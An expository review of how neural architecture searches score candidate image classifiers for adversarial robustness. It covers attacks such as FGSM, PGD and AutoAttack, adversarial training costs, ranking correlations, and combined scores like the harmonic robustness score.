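# Scoring neural network architectures for adversarial robustness during automated search

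## Architecture search, adversarial attacks and robust accuracy

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the design of neural networks. A program assembles networks from a defined set of layers and connections, scores each one, and keeps those with the highest scores. The score usually estimates how accurately a network will classify images it has not seen. Some researchers also want the search to find networks that correctly classify images deliberately altered to fool them. The altering procedure is called an adversarial attack, and a network's resistance to it is called adversarial robustness.

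Testing a network's robustness thoroughly takes far longer than testing its ordinary accuracy, and a search may need to score thousands of networks. Searches for robust networks therefore typically run one fast attack on each network and rank the networks by the result.

### The parts of a search

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides architecture search into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a survey of recent methods, still uses this division.

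The search space is the set of all networks the program may choose from. Each of them is a candidate. Many search spaces fix the overall shape of the network and vary only a cell, a small block of layers that the network repeats. The space that matters most for robustness research comes from Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, who made it small enough to train every candidate in it. Their cell has four nodes, with an edge from each node to every later one, so six edges in all. Each edge carries one of five operations:

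- a 3×3 convolution
- a 1×1 convolution
- 3×3 average pooling
- a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged
- "zeroize", which deletes the edge

Each node sums the inputs from its incoming edges. Only the cell differs between candidates. Every network starts with a convolution, followed by three stacks of five identical cells with a downsampling block between stacks, and ends with a classification layer.

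Five options on six edges give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Many of these are the same network written differently. For example, if a cell deletes every edge that leaves a node, the operations that feed that node make no difference. After merging such duplicates, Dong and Yang counted 6,466 distinct networks.

The search strategy determines which candidates are evaluated next. It can be as simple as random sampling. Evolutionary strategies make small changes to candidates that have already scored well, and other strategies use reinforcement learning or gradient descent. The choice matters little here, because all of these strategies depend on the scores.

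The straightforward way to score a candidate architecture is to train it in full and measure its accuracy on held-out images, but this takes a lot of compute. Elsken and colleagues cite an influential early search that used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks. Most later methods reduce the compute by training candidates briefly, letting them inherit weights from a supernet (one large network that contains every candidate), or computing a zero-cost proxy, a score that needs no training.

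Shortcuts for scoring architectures lose information even without adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, Dong and Yang compared accuracy after 12 epochs (passes through the training data) with accuracy after the full 200. The correlation was 0.91 when they planned the short run as a complete 12-epoch schedule, but 0.75 when they used the accuracy at the twelfth epoch of the long run.

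### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

Take an image $x$ that a network classifies correctly as class $y$. An adversarial example is a second image $x'$ that the network assigns to some other class, although $x'$ differs from $x$ by no more than a set amount:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The norm on the left is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Some papers measure the change by Euclidean distance instead.

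To find such an image, most attacks turn training around. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the right label. An attack holds the weights still and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed doing this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

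$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient gives which direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction.

For example, suppose an image has four pixels, $x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7)$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier computes $s = w \cdot x$ with weights $w = (1, -2, 2, -1)$. It answers "cat" if $s$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. For this image, $s = 0.6 - 0.8 + 1.0 - 0.7 = 0.1$, so it answers "cat", which we assume is correct. With the usual logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, the gradient with respect to the image is about $-0.475\,w$, and its signs are $(-, +, -, +)$. With a budget of 0.05, FGSM produces $x' = (0.55, 0.45, 0.45, 0.75)$. The new score is $0.55 - 0.90 + 0.90 - 0.75 = -0.2$, so the answer changes to "dog".

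The score fell by 0.3, which is the budget (0.05) times the sum of the absolute weights (6). For a linear classifier, no other change within the budget can lower the score further. So if the budget were 0.01, FGSM would lower the score by only 0.06, the answer would stay "cat", and this would prove that no adversarial example exists within that budget. Real images are easy to attack because the sum has one term per pixel value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM, with a large budget of 0.25, raised it to 99%.

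Deep networks are not linear, and for them a failed FGSM step proves nothing. The gradient at $x$ may point the wrong way a short distance off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starting it from a random point within the budget. The measured accuracy depends on the attack. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

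Papers run PGD with different settings. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023), for instance, used 40 steps and pushed each image towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. A badly chosen step size can make the attack look weaker than it is. Adaptive PGD (APGD), introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At intervals, it checks whether fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or whether the best loss has stalled. In either case, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. One version uses cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss. Another uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to keep working when a very confident network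 makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses only a network's output scores, not its gradients. It therefore still works under gradient masking, where the gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial images exist. The attack first covers the image with random vertical stripes. It then repeatedly recolours a randomly placed square, using the full perturbation budget, and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The squares shrink as the attack goes on.

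AutoAttack combines both versions of APGD with Square and with FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's prediction. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13. AutoAttack is still the usual test. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) call it the community standard in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* and run it at 8/255.

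AutoAttack is also slow. With Croce and Hein's settings, an image that is still correctly classified at the end has gone through 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries, while FGSM needs only one gradient. Searches that must score thousands of candidates therefore use FGSM or a short run of PGD.

### Adversarial training and its price

Networks that have seen only clean images in training (standard training) tend to collapse under attack. A small network for handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues trained this way fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM. The most successful remedy so far is adversarial training, which they wrote as a min-max problem:

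$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice a few steps of PGD approximate the solution. The training program repeats these steps for every image at every update because the weights have changed. The same kind of digit network, trained this way, kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack tested.

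Adversarial robustness depends on architecture as well as training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks with too little capacity learned nothing useful from adversarial training and gave the same answer for every image, even though they could learn the task from clean images. Larger networks were able to learn from adversarial training. Findings like this make a search for robust architectures worth trying.

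Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs another of each, so training with $T$ steps takes about $T + 1$ times as much computation as standard training, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. With seven steps, a common choice, it takes about eight times as much. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), seven-step training of a single wide CIFAR-10 network took about four days on one GPU. That paper proposed a variant that needs less computation because it gets the gradients for the image and the weights from the same backward pass.

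This factor applies to every candidate that a search trains. In *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained all 6,466 networks in the NAS-Bench-201 space. Training and testing them once on one dataset took about 34 hours on 350 GPUs, or a little under two GPU-hours per network. Three repetitions on each of three datasets took roughly 107,000 GPU-hours in total, even though the networks are small and were trained for only 50 epochs.

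### Every attack gives an upper bound

The quantity a search for robust networks is after is robust accuracy: the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed alteration. This is the definition in *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust networks. For a deep network, checking every alteration of an image is in general computationally intractable. An attack checks some of them. If it finds an adversarial example, the image is certainly not safe. If it finds none, the image may be safe, or the attack may have missed something. Hence, for any network $f$ and any attack,

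$$\text{robust accuracy}(f) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}(f).$$

Accuracy measured under a particular attack is an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, so a weak attack can make the network look more robust than it is, but never less. Many papers call the measured figure "robust accuracy", which hides the fact that it is only a bound. Adding attacks never loosens the bound and can tighten it, because different attacks break different images. For a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, AutoAttack's four component attacks each left between 44.28% and 53.10% of images correctly classified when run alone, and all four together left 44.04%.

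A lower bound on robust accuracy would limit how much accuracy under attack could overestimate it. Certification methods provide such a bound by proving that some images cannot be successfully attacked, but *RobustBench* leaves these methods out because they often badly underestimate robustness, especially for networks not trained for certification. For networks that are, the two bounds can be close. Croce and Hein report a digit classifier with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 93.96%. Such cases are rare, and for most networks accuracy under AutoAttack is the best available estimate of robust accuracy.

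The inequality bounds each network's robust accuracy separately, so it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If an attack that uses little compute overstated every candidate's robust accuracy by exactly five points, the ranking would still be correct. Ranking errors arise when the overstatement varies between candidates, for example when it is thirty points for a fragile network and two for a robust one.

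### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Two statistics measure how well one ordering of $n$ candidates matches another. Both run from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for perfect agreement. Spearman's ρ starts from the difference $d$ between each candidate's two ranks. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} .$$

Kendall's τ compares two orderings of the same $n$ candidates. It is the number of pairs they rank the same way minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$.

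Suppose a search had used only the cross-entropy version of APGD to score five of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy under APGD (%) | Rank | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61.74 | 3 | 59.53 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 57.00 | 4 | 53.42 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 44.75 | 5 | 44.04 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 71.40 | 2 | 36.45 | 4 | 4 |
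| E | 89.48 | 1 | 0.00 | 5 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/120 = −0.6. The two attacks rank three of the ten pairs in the same order (A and B, A and C, B and C) and the other seven in opposite orders, so τ = (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4. A search that ranked architectures by APGD would have picked E, which has no robustness. The negative correlations are due to D and E, since APGD orders A, B and C correctly and overstates the robust accuracy of each by less than four points.

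The example includes D and E deliberately, but they are not unusual in this collection. Across all 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein list at this budget, the same formula gives a ρ of about 0.17. However, those networks are published defences trained with many different methods. Candidates in a search share one training recipe and differ only in architecture, so there is no reason to expect the same ρ for them.

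Kendall's τ gives the probability that a low-compute score orders two randomly chosen candidates correctly, which is $(1 + \tau)/2$. But a search depends on ranking the few best candidates correctly, and a score with a high correlation over the whole search space can still order those candidates almost at random. Dong and Yang found that, even for clean accuracy alone, the correlation between validation and test results dropped sharply when they considered only the best networks.

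An attack that takes little compute can give badly wrong robustness estimates for every candidate and still rank them well, or give nearly correct estimates for most of them and still rank the least robust one first. When does the ranking from one such attack agree with the ranking under the strongest attacks?

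## How a search measures a candidate's accuracy under attack

An architecture can't classify anything until it has weights, so a search must get weights for each candidate before attacking it. The search then attacks images that weren't used in the candidate's training and counts how many the candidate still classifies correctly. Two searches that use the same attack can still rank the same candidates differently if they get the weights in different ways or compute the attack on different networks.

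### RobNet, an early example

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, wanted to compare many architectures under adversarial training. Training each one separately would have taken too long, so they built a supernet and used it to find a family of networks called RobNet. Each of the 14 edges in the supernet's cell can carry a 3×3 separable convolution (a form of convolution that needs less computation), a skip connection, both or neither. This gives 4¹⁴, or about 270 million, possible cells.

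For each batch of training images, their program did the following:

1. It switched off a random set of operations in the supernet, so that one candidate remained.
2. It attacked the batch with seven steps of PGD, using that candidate's gradients.
3. It updated the candidate's weights on the attacked images. The new weights stayed in the supernet, where every other candidate with the same operations also uses them.

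After this training, Guo and colleagues drew 1,000 candidates at random and adversarially trained each one separately for three more epochs, starting from its inherited weights. They then ran a white-box PGD attack, which uses the candidate's own weights and gradients, on validation images. Each candidate's score was its accuracy under this attack. The average was 50.3%, and most candidates scored close to that, but many scored far lower.

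The three epochs of fine-tuning raised the scores a lot. Guo and colleagues explain that supernet training has to maintain the performance of all candidates at once. A convolution in the supernet has to work in millions of different cells, so its weights are a compromise, and fine-tuning adapts them to one cell. The compromise may suit some candidates better than others, so without fine-tuning, a candidate could rank highly just because it happens to work with weights shaped by other candidates.

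Guo and colleagues used the scores mainly to find out what robust architectures have in common. They took the 300 best and 300 worst candidates and fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their lists of operations. It classified 98.7% of these 600 correctly, and nearly all of its coefficients were positive, so candidates with more operations in the cell tended to be more robust. The 98.7% overstates how predictable robustness is, because they measured it on the data used for fitting and left out the 400 middling candidates. They then selected a few architectures and adversarially trained them in full. The best, RobNet-free, reached 52.57% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 47.46% for DenseNet-121, the best human-designed network in the comparison.

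### Discarding candidates before fine-tuning

RobNet-free came from a much larger search space, in which every cell could be different. To avoid fine-tuning too many weak candidates, Guo and colleagues first compared how each cell processes clean and attacked images.

A cell receives a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers, and outputs another stack. Each grid in a stack is a channel. Write $F^{in}_{l,s,t}(x)$ for the list of all input values of cell $l$ at grid position $(s,t)$, and $F^{out}_{l,s,t}(x)$ for the output values there. The "flow of solution procedure" (FSP) matrix multiplies every input channel by every output channel and averages over the $h \times w$ positions:

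$$G_l(x) = \frac{1}{hw} \sum_{s=1}^{h} \sum_{t=1}^{w} F^{in}_{l,s,t}(x)\, F^{out}_{l,s,t}(x)^{\top}.$$

An entry is large if its input channel and its output channel are strongly active in the same places. The FSP distance is the average squared change in this matrix when the attacked image $x'$ replaces the clean image $x$:

$$L_l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \| G_l(x) - G_l(x') \|_2^2 .$$

For example, suppose a cell has one input channel, one output channel and two positions. If the input is (1, 2) and the output is (3, 1), the matrix has the single entry (1·3 + 2·1)/2 = 2.5. If the attack changes only the output, to (1, 3), the entry becomes 3.5 and the squared change is 1.

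In a sample of 50 candidates, those with a larger FSP distance in the deeper cells tended to have a larger gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. So Guo and colleagues drew 300 candidates, averaged the distance over the last ten cells of each, and discarded those whose average was above 0.006, which left 68. They fine-tuned each of these for three epochs and picked the one with the highest accuracy under attack.

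The filter still needs an attack to produce $x'$, but it avoided 232 of the 300 fine-tuning runs. Its weakness is that it tracks the gap, not accuracy under attack. A poor candidate that falls from 40% to 35% has a smaller gap than a good one that falls from 85% to 52%. The later measurement will catch the mistake if the filter keeps the poor candidate, but not if it discards the good one, because discarded candidates are never measured.

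### Where the weights come from

The most reliable way to get weights is to train every candidate in full, as Wu and colleagues did for the NAS-Bench-201 space. Even then the ranking is somewhat noisy, because training the same network twice gives different weights. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) adversarially trained each of two networks ten times. The standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.7 percentage points for one and 0.9 for the other. Two candidates less than a point apart could easily swap places if retrained.

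Short training biases the search towards candidates that learn quickly. In NERO-Net, an evolutionary search, each candidate gets between 10 and 30 minutes of standard training. Valentim and colleagues looked at the best candidate from each of 100 generations in five runs. Of these 500 candidates, 322 had hit the 30-minute limit, most after only about 50 epochs. Training the overall winner for 350 epochs raised its accuracy under FGSM from 33% to 48%. A time limit also disadvantages large networks, since they get through fewer epochs in the same time.

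Inheriting weights takes the least compute. Gambella and colleagues list two robust searches built on DARTS, a widely used method with shared weights, that took about 0.5 and 4.3 GPU-days. Adversarially training the whole NAS-Bench-201 space once took about 500 GPU-days. But the shared weights can be a poor compromise. Guo and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that inherited weights rank candidates in nearly the same order as separate training does. That finding was about clean accuracy, so the order may not hold under attack.

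In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) measured how large the loss can be. They trained a supernet with more than 10¹⁹ candidates, based on ResNet, a standard family of networks. When they picked candidates at random during training, much as Guo and colleagues had, even the most accurate one ended up about 13 points below a separately trained ResNet-50. They raised the best accuracy under attack by 14 points by starting with the largest network and bringing in smaller ones in stages, first narrower networks, then shallower ones, then ones with fewer channels inside each block. *SOLAR* (2025) instead goes through all the widths of the supernet at every training step and computes a fresh attack for each. It also gives each width its own output layer, so that the widths share less. *RAM-NAS* (2025), which describes a search aimed at robot vision, reports that better supernet training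 can make inherited weights perform about as well as fine-tuned ones, at least for clean accuracy.

How much the compromise matters depends on whether the winning network is retrained. Guo and colleagues retrained theirs from scratch, so any difference between the inherited weights and the retrained ones could distort the ranking. Mousavi and colleagues kept the inherited weights in the finished network, so their search was right to give a low rank to a candidate that worked badly with them.

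Their search added another kind of error. They attacked 2,000 candidates with PGD-20, trained a small network to predict the results from each candidate's dimensions, and then used only the predictions in the search. On 300 other candidates, the typical prediction error was about 0.7 points, which is small enough to tell good candidates from bad ones but perhaps too large to pick the best of several good ones.

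### Which images, and what share of them

A search should score candidates on images that are not used for training or for the final test. Scoring on training images partly rewards memorisation, and scoring on test images means the final test is no longer independent. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Valentim and colleagues divided the training images into 43,000 for training, 3,500 for deciding when to stop training and 3,500 for scoring, and kept the test images out of the search.

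With fewer scoring images, the search can detect only larger differences between candidates. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.5 points with 10,000. Using the same images for every candidate makes comparisons more reliable, because an unusually hard image lowers all the scores together, but a one-point lead on 1,000 images is still weak evidence that one candidate is more robust.

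Papers also calculate accuracy under attack over different sets of images. The usual score is the share of all scoring images that the candidate classifies correctly after the attack, so an image it already got wrong counts as a failure. Valentim and colleagues attack only the images that the candidate already classified correctly, and report the share of those that it still gets right. Their best candidate had a clean accuracy of 87.49% and scored 33.25% on this measure, which is equivalent to 29.1% of all images.

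A ranking can reverse depending on whether accuracy under attack is measured over all images or only over those the candidate classified correctly before the attack. Suppose candidate A has a clean accuracy of 90% and keeps 40% of its correct answers under attack, while B has a clean accuracy of 60% and keeps 50%. B keeps a larger share of its correct answers, but A classifies 36% of all images correctly under attack and B only 30%. In the extreme case, a network that answers "cat" for every image keeps all of its correct answers. Valentim and colleagues found candidates like this and called the problem a "robustness trap". They now penalise any candidate that gives the same answer for more than 90% of images, and skip the attack on it. Their scoring formula also gives clean accuracy some weight.

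### Images attacked in advance on another network

The attacks described so far use the candidate's own gradients, so the search has to rerun them for each candidate. Some early searches avoided this by generating one set of adversarial images beforehand, using other networks, and testing every candidate on it. This can work because adversarial images often transfer, meaning an image made to fool one network also fools others.

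Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, stored 2,812 adversarial images for a search that later papers call R-NAS. They generated the images by attacking ResNet, two defended versions of ResNet, and CapsNet, a rather different kind of network. Some attacks changed only a few pixels, by any amount, and others changed many pixels slightly. Both kinds used evolutionary algorithms that query a network repeatedly, so running them on every candidate would have been too slow. Testing a candidate on the stored images takes only one forward pass per image and no gradients.

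In *RoCo-NAS*, Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues made 9,791 images the same way, using DenseNet, LeNet, ResNet and VGG-16. Their search ran for 20 generations with a population of 40, and they trained each candidate for 25 epochs before scoring it. Using stored images saves time, and they argued that a varied set also keeps the search from favouring resistance to one attack.

These images exploit the weaknesses of the networks they came from, so a candidate may classify them correctly because it is robust or because it has different weaknesses. This effect appears in results from Guo and colleagues, who adversarially trained six architectures. They ran 100 steps of PGD on a second, separately trained copy of each to make a set of images, then tested every network on every set. Each network did worst on the set made from its own architecture. The table compares two of these sets with a direct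 attack.

| Network | PGD on the network itself (%) | Images made on ResNet-18 (%) | Images made on WideResNet-28-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-free | 52.57 | 66.64 | 65.05 |
| RobNet-large | 49.24 | 59.63 | 59.72 |
| DenseNet-121 | 47.46 | 61.42 | 60.28 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 46.90 | 57.89 | 55.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 45.35 | 56.24 | 56.38 |
| ResNet-18 | 45.10 | 54.28 | 56.44 |

Ranking the networks by their accuracy on adversarial images made on ResNet-18 gives almost the correct order, swapping only DenseNet-121 and RobNet-large (ρ = 0.94). Using images made on WideResNet-28-10 instead moves that network from fourth place to last and ResNet-18 from last to fourth (ρ = 0.71). ResNet-18 ranks higher than WideResNet-28-10 in this case because it is less like the network the images were made on, even though it is no more robust.

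A correlation of 0.71 is tolerable, but a search that applies the score over many generations can drift towards architectures that are unlike the source networks and no more robust than their competitors. Using several source networks should reduce this problem, though in RoCo-NAS about 69% of the images came from two of the four, LeNet and VGG-16.

RoCo-NAS offers some evidence that stored images can help a search find more robust networks. Geraeinejad and colleagues compared one of its networks with one of similar size from a search that ignored robustness. Under a weak PGD attack on the networks themselves, the RoCo-NAS network had 56.56% accuracy and the other had 50.96%, but this was only one pair of networks. The evidence for R-NAS is weaker. Its winning architecture classified 58% of the adversarial images correctly, well ahead of the winners of two other searches, but the test used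 the same sort of images as the search.

Most later researchers have not been convinced that transferred images are enough. *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) criticises R-NAS for using only these images and adds four white-box attacks. Valentim and colleagues consider stored images an inadequate substitute for attacking the candidate, and run FGSM on each candidate directly.

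### Counting gradient passes

A convenient unit of compute is the gradient pass, which is one forward and one backward pass through the network for one image. FGSM uses one gradient pass per image, and PGD uses one per step for each image. Both also use a final forward pass to check the network's answer. Testing 1,000 candidates on 1,000 images each therefore takes a million gradient passes with FGSM, and a million per step with PGD.

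The same unit also measures training compute. Seven-step adversarial training takes eight passes per image, so three epochs on 50,000 images take 3 × 50,000 × 8 = 1.2 million passes per candidate.

| Work for 1,000 candidates | Gradient passes |
|---|---|
| FGSM on 1,000 images | 1 million |
| PGD-20 on 1,000 images | 20 million |
| 100-step PGD on 1,000 images | 100 million |
| Fine-tuning for 3 epochs with 7-step PGD | 1.2 billion |
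| Full training for 200 epochs with 7-step PGD | 80 billion |

FGSM takes a twentieth of the compute of PGD-20, but for many searches the saving is small relative to the total. If a search fine-tunes every candidate as Guo and colleagues did, replacing FGSM with PGD-20 adds less than 2% to the total compute, and even 100 steps add only about 8%. The increase is also small with standard training. In NERO-Net, 50 epochs on 43,000 images take 2.15 million passes, and PGD-20 on all 3,500 scoring images would add at most 70,000, or about 3%. Valentim and colleagues cite efficiency as a reason for using FGSM, but a better reason is that a stronger attack would push the accuracy of nearly all their candidates, which have no adversarial training, close to zero.

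The amount of computation the attack needs does matter when the search uses inherited weights without fine-tuning, because the attack is then nearly all there is to compute. It also matters for AutoAttack, which would need up to 1.9 billion gradient passes and 5 billion queries for the same million pairs. One compromise is to give most candidates a fast measurement and only some a slow one. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this bi-fidelity search in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*.

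In Guo and colleagues' comparison of nine adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

### Searches in which a language model proposes the designs

Since about 2024, some searches have used a large language model to propose candidates. Zhong, Cao and colleagues applied this idea to robustness in *Large Language Model Assisted Adversarial Robustness Neural Architecture Search* (2024), using Google's Gemini to propose cells from the NAS-Bench-201 space. Searches in that space don't need to run new attacks, because Jung and colleagues and Wu and colleagues have published every distinct network's accuracy under attack.

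A language model makes the measurement harder outside such a space. Many of these searches let the model rewrite a network's code freely, so the candidates have no common supernet to inherit weights from and the search has to train each one separately, as *CoLLM-NAS* (2025) points out. *CoLLM-NAS* instead has the language model choose among the sub-networks of a supernet. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) shortens training by filtering candidates on their accuracy after a single epoch, while *RZ-NAS* (Ji, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces training with zero-cost proxies. Those proxies estimate ordinary accuracy, but *TRNAS* (2025) introduces one for robustness.

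Most recent work with language models aims at ordinary accuracy. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026), for example, reports gains on CIFAR-10 and two other standard image sets. *GraphIR* (2026) also tests its networks on data that differ systematically from the training data. This measures a kind of robustness, but not adversarial robustness, because the shifted test set is the same for every candidate, whereas a white-box attack adapts each image to the weaknesses of the candidate being tested.

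## Combining clean accuracy and accuracy under attack into one score

The search measures each candidate's clean accuracy $C$ and its accuracy under attack $A$. To rank candidates, it needs either a single number or a rule for cases where one candidate has the higher $C$ and another the higher $A$.

### Why accuracy under attack is not enough

If $A$ is a share of all images, it already accounts for the mistakes a candidate makes without any attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into the ordinary error on clean images and the boundary error, which comes from images that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across its decision boundary. For the best candidate in NERO-Net, the clean error was 12.5% and FGSM changed the answer on a further 58.4% of images, for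 a total error of 70.9%.

A search could therefore rank candidates by $A$ alone, but two candidates with the same $A$ can differ widely in clean accuracy. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adversarial Robustness* that a network with poor clean accuracy is of little use where most images are unaltered.

Raising one of the two numbers also tends to lower the other. According to *Robust Alignment* (2026), adversarial training always reduces clean accuracy as it increases robustness, although some theoretical work suggests that this may be avoidable. For example, ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 93.48% after standard training by Devaguptapu and colleagues, but 84.09% after adversarial training in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024). A search that ignored $C$ might lose ten points of it to gain one point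 of $A$.

### Weighted sums

The simplest score is $wC + (1-w)A$, where $C$ is clean accuracy, $A$ is accuracy under attack, and the weight $w$ is between 0 and 1. In *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020) set $w$ to one half. They measured $A$ with FGSM instead of seven-step PGD and used only half of their validation images, which reduced the time per candidate from 25 minutes to 3. R-NAS, the early search with stored adversarial images, also weighted the two accuracies equally, by adding them.

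With equal weights, a point of clean accuracy is always worth a point of accuracy under attack. A candidate with $C$ = 95% and $A$ = 5% therefore ties with one that has 50% for both, though hardly anyone would consider them equally good.

How much each number influences the ranking also depends on how widely it varies across the candidates, not only on its weight. If the candidates' clean accuracies all lie between 84% and 86% while their accuracies under attack range from 30% to 50%, the ranking depends almost entirely on $A$, even with equal weights.

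Larger networks tend to be more robust, so a score made only of $C$ and $A$ favours large candidates. This is a problem if the designer plans to widen the winner to a target size, because a small candidate might have done better at that size. Ning and colleagues trained eight supernets of different widths, scored each candidate in all of them, and fitted a curve to predict its score at the target size.

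Two of their candidates ranked differently depending on the width of the supernet. In a narrow supernet, the first scored 0.594 and the second 0.572. In the widest, the first scored 0.636 and the second 0.648, although the second needed about a fifth less computation. After full adversarial training, the network they found for a target of 1,560 million operations per image had 85.1% clean accuracy and 56.4% accuracy under seven-step PGD. RobNet-free, which is about the same size, had 82.8% and 55.1%.

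### The harmonic mean

Devaguptapu and colleagues proposed the Harmonic Robustness Score (HRS), which is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

$$\text{HRS} = \frac{2CA}{C + A}.$$

The harmonic mean of the two accuracies is never more than twice the smaller one, so a high clean accuracy can't make up for an accuracy under attack near zero. In tests on CIFAR-10, ProxylessNAS, a network from an ordinary architecture search, had 97.92% clean accuracy and 3.22% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. DenseNet-169, designed by hand, had 94.74% and 26.21%. The ordinary averages are 50.6 and 60.5, but the harmonic means are 6.2 and 41.1. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) still uses the harmonic mean for this reason.

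When $A$ is small, HRS is close to $2A$, and clean accuracy barely affects it. Devaguptapu and colleagues list ten CIFAR-10 networks, all with standard training, and HRS ranks them in the same order as accuracy under PGD alone. They call the choice of PGD arbitrary, but using FGSM in the formula instead would change the order considerably.

A proposed variant of HRS adjusts for size when comparing networks of the same family. It multiplies HRS by the number of parameters in a baseline network and divides by the number in the network being scored. The correction is crude because halving both a network's parameters and its HRS leaves the adjusted score unchanged.

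Weighted versions of the harmonic mean let a designer favour one of the accuracies. Devaguptapu and colleagues and Valentim and colleagues, who built NERO-Net, both use a parameter β, but they put it in different places:

$$\text{HRS}_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,CA}{\beta^2 C + A}, \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,CA}{C + \beta^2 A}.$$

The first formula is from Devaguptapu and colleagues and the second from NERO-Net. Taking reciprocals shows the difference:

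$$\frac{1}{\text{HRS}_\beta} = \frac{1}{1+\beta^2}\left(\frac{1}{C} + \frac{\beta^2}{A}\right), \qquad \frac{1}{F_\beta} = \frac{1}{1+\beta^2}\left(\frac{\beta^2}{C} + \frac{1}{A}\right).$$

As β increases, $\text{HRS}_\beta$ approaches accuracy under attack, while $F_\beta$ approaches clean accuracy. Setting β = 4 in one formula is the same as setting β = 1/4 in the other, so a reported value of β can't be interpreted without the formula.

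NERO-Net uses β = 4. Its best candidate had $C$ = 0.8749 and $A$ = 0.3325, which gives

$$F_4 = \frac{17 \times 0.8749 \times 0.3325}{0.8749 + 16 \times 0.3325} = \frac{4.945}{6.195} = 0.798 .$$

With the same β, the formula from Devaguptapu and colleagues would give 0.345.

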